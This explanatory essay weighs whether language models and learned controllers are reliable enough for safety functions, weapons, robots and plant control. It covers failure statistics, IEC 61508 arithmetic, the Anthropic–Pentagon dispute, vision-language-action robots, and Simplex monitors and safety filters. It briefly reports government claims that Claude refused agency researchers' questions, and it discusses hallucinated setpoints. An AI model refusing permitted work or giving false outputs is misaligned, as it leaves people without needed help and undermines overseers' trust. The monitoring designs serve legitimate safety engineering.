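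*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) examines how learned controllers fail by sorting self-driving car crashes in California in 2023 into four groups. In half of the crashes, a vehicle hit the self-driving car from behind, possibly after the car braked for an obstacle that did not exist. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other road users, 10% involved objects that the car missed, and 7% involved bad plans. Developers had anticipated only the missed objects and bad plans, so the problems behind the other 83% emerged after the cars were on the road.

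The figure of one half probably overstates the share due to false detections. About 30% of human drivers' crashes also involve a vehicle struck from behind, and Cummings's NeurIPS paper reports about twice as many false detections as missed ones, with false detections making up a fifth of the total. Shares of crashes don't show how often the cars crash, and these cars' networks process camera, radar and lidar data rather than generating text. The record supports her claim that learned controllers fail in ways their designers did not foresee, but it gives no failure rate for a language model.

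### What newer models have overtaken

Much of Cummings's evidence on reasoning concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, because it was the most recent model with many published studies of its reasoning. In those studies, GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts without significant human help. It succeeded at route planning in 10.3% of cases, or 14.7% when researchers had it visualise the grid.

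These scores no longer describe the leading models. By late 2026, those models could solve research-level mathematics problems and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, so the general claim that generative AI cannot do mathematics or plan is out of date. The evidence on spatial reasoning was less relevant from the start because its highest figure, 53.3%, comes from image generators such as DALL-E, although Cummings's 2026 paper appears to attribute it to GPT-4. But success at mathematics and programming does not show that a model can judge distances from camera images or route a vehicle around an obstacle, so this part of her case should be retested rather than dismissed.

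The hallucination rates she cites are harder to update because they depend heavily on the task. They include 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing, 58% in legal analysis, and OpenAI's figures of 33% to 79% for 2025 models answering difficult factual questions from memory. None of these figures measures how often a model would misread a pressure gauge.

Better scores do not meet Cummings's condition, because a lower average error rate does not show when the next error will occur. She gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that is more likely to see phantom obstacles in tunnels because of shadows. Designers who knew this could fit brighter headlights. She finds no reliable way to predict when a language model will hallucinate or how large the error will be.

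If errors became rare enough, however, it might not matter that nobody could predict each one. Engineers accept random failures in motors and switches when they are rare enough. Deciding how rare failures must be is the job of functional safety, the discipline that sets and verifies limits on dangerous equipment failures.

### The argument from functional safety

A safety function is an action that keeps equipment out of a dangerous state, such as closing the gas valve when a burner's flame goes out. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for these functions, based on how much risk the function must remove. For a function that operates continuously or often, each level specifies a permitted range of dangerous failures per hour.

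| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show a rate below the band's upper limit | Time for one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the standard instead limits the probability that it fails when needed, to below 1 in 10 at SIL 1 and below 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4.

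The last two columns follow from a short calculation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system runs for $n$ hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous failures is below about $3/n$ per hour. To show that the rate is below one per million hours, they need 3 million failure-free hours, or about 342 years for one unit. A thousand units could do it in 125 days, provided that they ran under representative conditions and nobody changed the software. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

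Developers replace language models every few months, and each new version would need a new record. Ordinary test scores cannot replace that record. A perfect score on 1,000 questions only bounds the error rate at 0.3% per question, so a controller that consulted the model once a second could still receive about 11 wrong answers an hour. At that rate, keeping dangerous failures below one per million hours would require that no more than about one error in 11 million be dangerous.

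Engineers normally rely on more than operating hours. The failure rates in IEC 61508 mainly concern random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Software fails because of faults in its design, so the standard requires a controlled development process. Engineers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code, and review and test it. They cannot do this for a language model, because nobody specified its behaviour in advance and its parameters do not correspond to individual requirements. The model therefore has neither the operating record nor the traceable design that would justify claiming a low failure rate.

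The same arithmetic applies to human operators and ordinary software. No operator has 342 years of experience, and nobody tests a program for that long before using it. Requiring such a record would exclude much of what already runs industrial plants.

Objectors can answer that engineers have other grounds for trusting conventional programs and human operators. A program that is simple enough to review can earn trust through its development process. To guard against human error, plants have automatic shutdowns, so a demanding safety function does not depend on one person. Engineers treat ordinary controllers with similar caution. Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, they may not assume a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours for a controller that does not meet the standard, and separate equipment has to provide any further protection.

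A language model could in principle play a similar role, with a verified safety filter to block its dangerous commands. The comparison with humans and software is therefore a good argument against banning language models from control systems entirely, but it does not justify letting one perform the safety function itself. Adding more copies of the model would help little, since they would tend to misread the same unusual situation in the same way.

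### Guidance, standards and law

Government agencies recommend a similar limit. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies use the Purdue model, which arranges a plant's systems in levels from the field equipment up to the business offices.

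| Level | Systems | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or production line | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
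| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and analysis of plant data |

The agencies say that predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This is a description of usual practice, not a prohibition. The agencies are much firmer about safety, advising that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may be unreliable and can hallucinate.

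The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI's output falls below a set standard, the plant should revert to conventional automation or manual control. But the agencies recognise that human oversight also has weaknesses, because false alarms distract operators and people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant without it. The guidance is not binding, and its advice about language models is based on their general properties rather than measured failure rates in plants.

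An engineer who wants to certify a language model for a safety function has few standards to apply. The agencies note that international AI standards mostly address office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults above SIL 1. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, discusses methods and risks but sets no requirements.

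The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, document the system and allow for human oversight, but these duties had not taken effect by late 2026. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

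In 2026, the reliability of language models became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human involvement.

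In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, and he supported partially autonomous ones like those used in Ukraine. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he said nobody has found a technical solution to "a basic unpredictability" in AI models.

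Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, accused Amodei of wanting to control the US military personally. The disagreement was also about who should decide how the armed forces use a model. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the rejection a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. On 3 March, the Secretary of War barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain.

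Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, under a law about the risk that an adversary may compromise a system. But in September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the company's exclusion by two votes to one, under a different law that covers risks from any person.

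The Pentagon's case in Washington also depended on reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government presented evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and argued that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. The majority found this concern reasonable but did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon.

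Anthropic worried that a model might act wrongly, while the Pentagon worried that it might refuse to act. Reducing one risk can increase the other, because a model that refuses less often may also carry out more mistaken orders. The case was still unresolved in November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely.

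Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic's limits are too narrow. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action for a commander. Often the only difference between these systems and an autonomous weapon is the person who approves the recommendation, and automation bias may lead that person to approve it without checking it properly. Khlaaf concludes that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support. According to Amodei, US national security agencies already use Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

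How far her conclusion holds depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose a model recommends the wrong target in 10% of cases. If reviewers catch nine out of ten errors, 1% of all recommendations are wrong and still go ahead. If they catch one in ten, the figure is 9%, so review makes little difference. Khlaaf does not measure how well officers check recommendations, and she gives no source for her statement that generative models often have "50% accuracy". But under her argument, those who rely on human review have to show that it works at the speed of a military operation.

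Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support. A model could therefore generate a list of targets without falling under the directive. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law.

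### Testing instead of a ban

In her 2026 paper, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) published as her own view, Cummings recommends strict governance and testing of AI in weapons "rather than outright bans", because the same AI is used in home devices and aircraft route planners. She nevertheless calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons. Her two papers are consistent if strict testing is the rule for AI in general and generative AI stays out of weapons until it can meet her conditions.

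Cummings acknowledges that if a moratorium limited generative AI to simulated weapons, developers might never discover some of its failures. Neural networks improve through exposure to real conditions, and the frequency of phantom braking became clear only from data collected on real roads. She therefore proposes physical test ranges, where developers could expose systems to rare situations under controlled conditions, and a national research programme on predicting hallucinations. Governments and companies could share the cost of the ranges.

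A test range can reveal unexpected kinds of failure, but it cannot easily provide 3 million representative hours for each new model. Strict testing also requires staff and monitoring after deployment, and the Pentagon appears to lack both. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which may not use generative AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI, and that some projects were at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The division that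 helps teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the auditors considered the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest.

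## The case for letting the model choose the actions

Many developers of robots and self-driving cars do almost the opposite of what Cummings recommends. They train foundation models that take in a machine's camera images and choose its next movement.

The argument for letting the model choose the actions starts from a weakness of conventional controllers, which may fail in situations that engineers did not plan for. They suit a welding robot that works on the same kind of car door every minute, but nobody can list all the ways a shirt may lie in a laundry basket. Driving presents the same difficulty. According to IBTimes UK's *Hyundai and Aptiv Joint Venture Motional Revives Robotaxi Plan with AI-First Approach*, traditional self-driving systems, which often combine separate models for pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights, are costly to develop and struggle in new cities or unexpected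 conditions.

Recording more demonstrations has limited benefit. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) point out in *RT-2* that the most capable language and vision models learn from billions of tokens and images, and that robot data are unlikely to match that amount soon. A model trained on the web already has information about strawberries, soup spoons and the ways people ask for them. If the same network also moves the robot, it can use that information to handle objects that appear in no demonstration. Brohan and colleagues contrast this with using a language model only to choose among ready-made skills, in which case the controllers that carry out the skills gain nothing from the web data.

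Developers also hope that one model can control many different machines. A skill learned from demonstrations on a cheap, light arm could then carry over to an industrial arm, where demonstrations cost far more.

### How an image becomes a motor command

Researchers call these systems vision-language-action models (VLAs). Google DeepMind's RT-2 is now mainly of historical interest, but it is the easiest to understand because it represents movements as text.

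A program sends the model a picture from the robot's camera and asks what the robot should do to, say, pick up a can. The model replies with eight numbers, such as "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". The first indicates whether to end the task. The next three specify how the gripper moves along three axes, the following three how it rotates, and the last how far it opens. The program converts the numbers into a movement, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

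Each of the seven movement numbers can take 256 values, called bins. If the first axis allowed 5 cm of movement either way, each bin would cover about 0.4 mm, and 143 would mean a movement of about 6 mm. Other robots take joint commands instead. With 256 bins, a joint that turns 180 degrees moves in steps of 0.7 degrees. At the end of a one-metre arm, each step is about 1.2 cm, which is small enough for picking up a can but too large for inserting a plug.

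To teach a vision-language model this code, Brohan and colleagues reserved 256 tokens in its vocabulary for the bins. They then trained it on a mixture of web data and demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen. The resulting model, RT-2, learned to act by next-token prediction, with a log loss that ignores the distance between bins.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did roughly as well on familiar tasks as RT-1, a much smaller robot model. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places, it succeeded about twice as often. It could move an apple to a cup of the same colour, and a version that wrote a short plan before acting chose a rock as an improvised hammer. When Brohan and colleagues trained the same kind of network without the web-trained starting point, it performed very poorly. This supports their claim that the web knowledge caused the improvement,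 although a network that large would probably do badly on so little robot data in any case.

According to the RT-2 paper, the model learned no new motions from the web, only new situations in which to use the motions in its demonstrations. It was also slow. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three commands a second, and a version with 5 billion produced about five.

### What current models do instead

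Newer VLAs usually produce many commands at once, as continuous quantities. One of the most fully described is *π0.7*, from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It joins a vision-language model of 4 billion parameters, the backbone, to a smaller network called the action expert. The backbone processes up to four camera views, some recent frames and the instruction. The action expert uses the backbone's internal activity to produce a chunk of 50 future commands.

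The expert learns by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. During training, the algorithm takes a recorded chunk $a$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and blends them into $a_\tau=\tau a+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1. In its standard form, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(a_\tau,\tau,o)-(a-\epsilon)\big\|^2$$

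where $o$ stands for the images, joint positions and instruction, and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. When the robot runs, the expert starts from pure noise and takes five steps in the estimated directions, which turn the noise into a usable chunk.

Flow matching is more elaborate than predicting the movement directly, but it can represent the different ways people do the same task. Suppose half the demonstrators move the arm 10 cm to the left of a cup and half move it 10 cm to the right. A network trained to output one position with the smallest squared error outputs the middle, and the arm hits the cup. With flow matching, some draws of noise lead to the left and others to the right. Tokens can represent both routes too, but flow matching does so without dividing positions into bins, and its loss depends on distance.

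π0.7 therefore does not learn the actions it executes by next-token prediction. Its backbone still does learn that way, because Ai and colleagues train it with the log loss on a tokenised version of the same actions and stop the expert's training signal from altering it. The robot never uses those tokens. Other current models have a similar division. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, describe MolmoAct2 as a backbone connected to a continuous-action expert, and Nvidia's GR00T as a vision-language model with a dedicated module for generating actions.

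So arguments about the log loss on numbers apply to RT-2 and only indirectly to these successors. But the successors still learn by imitation, and a model that copies its recordings faithfully will copy the clumsy ones too. Ai and colleagues deal with this by labelling each training episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, they set the labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest in the data. In a laundry-folding experiment, they trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their data, with and without labels. Adding lower-quality data kept improving the labelled models but could make the unlabelled ones worse.

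Chunks also address the problem of speed. On a robot that accepts 50 commands a second, a chunk covers one second, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before a new chunk takes over. The arm therefore moves smoothly even though the model runs only two or three times a second, about as often as the largest RT-2. But the robot reacts more slowly. If a cup tips over just after the model receives an image, the arm may not respond for up to half a second, plus the 38 to 127 milliseconds of computation. Chunks and diffusion can also limit the growth of small errors, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025).

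Even here, the model does not drive the motors directly. Du and Chan note that language models cannot meet the sub-millisecond deadlines of inner control loops. In π0.7, a simple conventional controller moves the joints towards the positions the model chooses. The builders defend letting the model decide where the arm goes, several times a second, with no separate planner that could overrule it.

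### Results on robots

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on making espresso, building boxes, folding laundry and other household tasks. Without further training, the single model roughly matched earlier models that Physical Intelligence had specialised for each task, some of them through reward-based training. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors.

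The most striking test of π0.7 was folding a shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The training data contained folding by smaller robots but none by these arms. Ten experienced human operators, who had never folded a shirt with the arms either, made three attempts each by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time with the help of computer-generated images of the next goal. It did more than replay recorded motions, since it gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robots had tilted the gripper. The near-tie should be read cautiously, because thirty human attempts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way and the operators had no chance to practise.

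Other developers report similar patterns in their own tests. *DAM-VLA* (2026) compares performance on a pick-and-place task in familiar scenes and in scenes with new objects, backgrounds and distractions. *LM-X* (2026) covers seven tasks on four robots, with training on each task followed by 20 trials.

| Test | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, household tasks (Ai and colleagues) | Often above 90% | 60–80% | Developer |
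| *DAM-VLA*, pick and place | 91.4% | 82.2% | Developer |
| *LM-X*, seven tasks | 73.5% | – | Developer |
| Humanoid robot, five tasks (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0% for every model | – | Group of universities and companies |

The drop in unfamiliar conditions is moderate, as the builders' case predicts. A conventional controller written for one kitchen would normally fail altogether in another. Broad training seems to be at least part of the reason the drop isn't larger. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did much worse on new short tasks, while removing a random fifth did far less harm. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), a model with an extra stage of pre-training succeeded in 92.5% of short one-armed tasks, compared with 77.5% for a model without it. Stacking cubes, which needs more precision, showed a wider gap of 90% to 60%.

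Many of these numbers are unreliable because they come from small samples. *Beyond Data Scaling* used ten runs per task, and *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) used five. In *VLA-REPLICA*, one model never stacked a block under familiar conditions but did so once under unfamiliar ones, surely by chance. A model that succeeds in four trials out of five could have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

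Developers also choose the tasks on which they test their own models. *RoboArena* (2025) was an early attempt at a fairer test. Evaluators made more than 600 comparisons of seven models without knowing which model was which. RoboColosseum extends the method. Between September and October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues ran 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories. In each, two models attempted the same task on the same robot with the same objects. Five of the models were VLAs, and three were frontier AI agents, which are general-purpose systems available to anyone over the internet. The study is more independent than a developer's own test, though its authors appear to include people who worked on MolmoAct2.

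The agents performed about as well as the specialised VLAs. This supports the claim that broad knowledge is useful for physical tasks, but it also reflects the VLAs' modest performance, even though they are built specifically to control robots. None of the systems completed open-world tasks reliably.

In a second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of every task before testing it. GR00T N1.7 did best on one small arm, and π0.5, an older relative of π0.7, did best on two other robots, though GR00T N1.7 had beaten π0.5 by 50.7% to 36.4% in the LM-X tests. The rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, at 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the humanoid, no model finished any of the five tasks, and average progress was only 13% to 23%. One model can control many machines, but a good result on one is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

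The same holds for navigation. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) presents a single model that controls robot arms and also navigates. In simulated buildings absent from its training data, the model successfully followed 57.5% of one set of route instructions and 59.6% of a harder set. On the first set, it scored 0.6 percentage points higher than a specialised navigation model.

### What the builders concede

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they often cannot tell which tasks are new to π0.7, because its dataset is so large that it may contain a related skill they haven't noticed. They suspect that the model mostly recombines skills from its training data. They argue that this is the goal, because a user who wants a sweet potato cooked does not care whether the robot invented the movements.

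The model still fails at long, unfamiliar tasks if it receives only the overall goal. For example, π0.7 fails when told only to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which can take up to five minutes and several stages. But a person can guide it through the task step by step. Ai and colleagues trained a second model on recordings of this coaching to give the instructions, and the robot then did about as well without the person.

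Earlier models also tended to ignore instructions that conflicted with what robots usually did in similar training scenes. After training on many recordings of robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, they would do the same even when told to do the reverse. π0.7 handles this much better. For one reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed generated goal images, which take 1.25 seconds to produce on four data-centre graphics processors, while the model itself runs on a fifth processor.

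Models trained by imitation tend to recover poorly from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators make few mistakes to learn from. Physical Intelligence therefore includes failed episodes, human corrections and its earlier models' attempts in the training data. Leaving out the earlier models' attempts made its π0.7 model slower and less successful. Those attempts also included runs by the specialised models, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from learning to recover.

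These answers concern usefulness more than safety. Success rates measure how often a robot finishes its task, while functional safety standards limit how often it fails dangerously. A robot that attempts 20 shirts an hour and succeeds with 90% of them fails twice an hour. To meet even the weakest level of IEC 61508, no more than one in 200,000 of those failures could endanger anyone. That may be achievable with light arms in an empty room, because a failed fold usually leaves only a crumpled shirt, but the same success rate doesn't show that a heavy arm beside a person would meet the limit.

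Builders can fairly argue that no verified controller exists for folding laundry in a stranger's house, so the realistic alternative to letting the model choose the actions is often no robot. This argument is strong for household chores but weak for equipment that already has a proven controller.

### Driving

Driving is a harder test of the builders' case because a car, unlike a laundry robot, cannot try again after a mistake. Motional, the joint venture of Hyundai and Aptiv, has replaced its separate models and rules with one foundation model, which it hopes will make expansion to new cities quicker and cheaper. IBTimes UK reported that the company was carrying its own employees in Las Vegas with a safety operator in the driver's seat, and planned a public service without one by the end of 2026.

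Driverless taxis already carry passengers elsewhere. In *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected*, Jacobs lists Waymo's fleets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, Baidu's in several Chinese cities, and a service that WeRide and Uber launched in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. However, a car can drive itself using separate models and rules of the kind Motional has given up, so the lack of a driver does not show how the steering is chosen. Jacobs singles out the British company Wayve for relying on learning rather than rules, but Wayve was still aiming for driverless operation in 2026.

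The closest example of commercial use at scale is in consumer cars. DeepRoute.ai says in a press release, *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026), that more than 250,000 production vehicles carry its driving systems. It also describes a 40-billion-parameter VLA that drives, explains its decisions and judges whether a planned path is safe. It does not say that this model runs in those vehicles, and a model of that size would be hard to run in a car.

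To handle rare situations, DeepRoute.ai has the model search the company's recordings for near misses and prepare them for training. The company says this cuts each round from over five days to about 12 hours, which could speed up learning from events that the model recognises as dangerous. If the same model both drives and reviews the recordings, though, it may miss the same hazard in both tasks.

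Larger plans are further off. The ride-hailing company Bolt has chosen Nvidia's Alpamayo software for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe, as the journalist Fred Lambert reported in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (2026), but the work starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027. Foundation models are entering commercial driving, but these announcements do not show that one already drives a taxi without a human ready to take over. They give numbers of vehicles, but judging the builders' case would require a record of how often people had to intervene, over how many kilometres and on what roads.

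## The case for a slow supervisor above a conventional controller

Many control engineers favour a compromise between Cummings's moratorium and the builders' robots. A language model chooses goals and operating limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller runs the plant between those updates. The model can use a technician's note or an unusual combination of alarms, but the plant can stay stable without the model.

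### How the model fits into the loop

Du and Chan give this arrangement a mathematical form. At certain moments $t_k$, the model receives measurements, logs and instructions. It returns parameters $\theta$, such as a setpoint, a limit or a gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error). The controller $\kappa$ computes its commands $u$ from the plant's current state $x$ and the latest parameters:

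$$u(t)=\kappa\big(x(t);\,\theta(t_k)\big),\qquad t_k\le t<t_{k+1}$$

The controller's parameters stay fixed until the model's next answer, even though the state changes constantly. If the model stops answering, the controller keeps using its current parameters.

Engineers already know how to control plants over unreliable networks, where messages arrive late or not at all. Du and Chan match each weakness of the language model to a problem found in such networks.

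| Weakness of the model | Counterpart in a network | Effect on a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answers | Delay | The setpoint suits the room as it was when the model began computing |
| A failed call | Lost packet | The old setpoint stays in force |
| Numbers written as tokens | Quantisation (rounding) | 21.4°C may become 21°C |
| Hallucination | Disturbance | The heating aims for a wrong temperature |

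Control theory has established methods for delays, lost packets and rounding. Hallucination is harder to handle because a false setpoint can look just like a valid one. For hallucination, Du and Chan rely on their assumed limit on how often large errors occur.

A loop is input-to-state stable if bounded disturbances can push it only a bounded distance from its target and the effect of its starting position fades. If the inner loop has this property and the model's error is bounded in probability, the plant should usually stay near its target. How near depends on the size of the errors and how long the controller holds each of the model's answers.

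The result is only a design template because the designer of each system still has to establish both conditions. Engineers can often prove the first, but Du and Chan consider the lack of a bound on the model's error the most important open theoretical problem in the field. They find almost no stability proofs in the work they survey.

Repeatedly switching a controller between two parameter settings can make it unstable, even if it is stable with either one. Leaving enough time between changes usually prevents this, which is another reason to keep the supervisor slow.

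Engineers can get stronger guarantees if the model does not have to act while the plant is running. The model can write a controller's program in advance, and engineers can verify the program before they install it. Du and Chan place this approach at the safe end of a range, with robot models that choose their own movements at the other end. A supervisor falls in between, because engineers don't have time to review its answers, but the answers still pass through a controller they trust.

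### A thermostat with a language model

Suppose a language model chooses the setpoint for a room that should be at 21°C. Each minute, the heating closes a tenth of the gap between the room's temperature and the setpoint. If $e_t$ is the room's distance from 21°C after $t$ minutes and $\delta$ is the error in the setpoint, then

$$e_{t+1}=0.9\,e_t+0.1\,\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad |e_t|\le 0.9^t\,|e_0|+\max|\delta|$$

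The initial error fades, and the lasting error cannot exceed the largest error in the setpoint, so the loop is input-to-state stable. But if the model writes 210 instead of 21, the formula guarantees only that the room will end up no more than 189 degrees too hot. A real heater could not heat the room that much, but it would run at full power until the model corrected the number.

A simple program can clip every setpoint to the range from 18 to 24. It turns 210 into 24, which limits the lasting error to 3 degrees. An engineer can state this limit without knowing anything about the model, because it comes from the clip. If the model answers every 15 minutes and its next answer is right, a room that started at 21°C gets only 2.4 degrees too warm. If it answers every five minutes, the room gets only 1.2 degrees too warm.

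The clip cannot detect a wrong value inside the range. If the model relies on an outdated note and writes 18 for a room where a newborn now sleeps, the program accepts it. A range of 20 to 22 would limit the error to one degree, but it would also leave the model very little to decide.

A bound in probability may also be weaker than it seems. Suppose that 1% of the model's setpoints are wrong by more than a degree. If the model gives a setpoint every 15 minutes and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error a day is 62%. The errors may well not be independent, since one misleading note could spoil every answer until someone removes it.

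*ThermoLLM* (2026) describes a system much like this one, though only in a simulated building. Every 15 minutes, a language model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones over the next 75 minutes. A program checks the plan and applies only its first step. If the plan is invalid or the call fails, fixed rules immediately determine setpoints within the permitted range.

Evidence from real buildings is scarce. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) reviews 15 papers on language models that control heating and cooling, and 12 of them used only simulations. One system took about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough to choose which chillers to run but too slow for loops that act several times a second. The review also finds that instructions in a prompt cannot by themselves enforce limits on comfort or equipment. It recommends that, for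 now, the language model only suggest setpoints, which a physical model must approve.

### The Simplex architecture

Whether a command is safe often depends on the plant's state, which a fixed range ignores. The Simplex architecture accounts for this state. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally intended for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while a system was running. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in flight control and spacecraft.

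Simplex suits language models because engineers do not have to verify the high-performance controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because completely verifying realistic learned systems is still infeasible. The monitor does not need access to the model's internals either. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers that engineers cannot inspect, which include most commercial language models.

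The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 cm, its level can rise by 2 cm a second, and its emergency drain takes five seconds to open. The level could rise 10 cm while the drain opens, so the monitor must switch by 90 cm. If it switches at 95 cm, the tank could overflow before the drain opens.

The simple controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of this region as the main constraint on safe switching. If engineers overestimate the region, the monitor switches too late, and if they are too cautious, it repeatedly takes control from the model unnecessarily.

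### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of handing over to another controller. One common kind uses a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is positive while the plant is safe and zero at the limit. For a plant that follows $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, the filter chooses the command $u$ closest to the proposed one that satisfies

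$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

The left side is the rate at which the safety margin $h$ changes. The function $\alpha$ increases with the margin and is zero at the limit. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when it is large, but must shrink more slowly as the plant nears the limit and cannot shrink at all at the limit.

The tank of water with an electric heater shows how this works. In continuous time, its equation is roughly $\dot x=-0.05x+0.4u$, with $x$ in degrees above the surroundings, $u$ in kilowatts and time in minutes. Suppose the water must stay below 60 degrees above its surroundings. With $h(x)=60-x$ and $\alpha(h)=0.1h$, the inequality becomes

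$$u\le 15-0.125\,x$$

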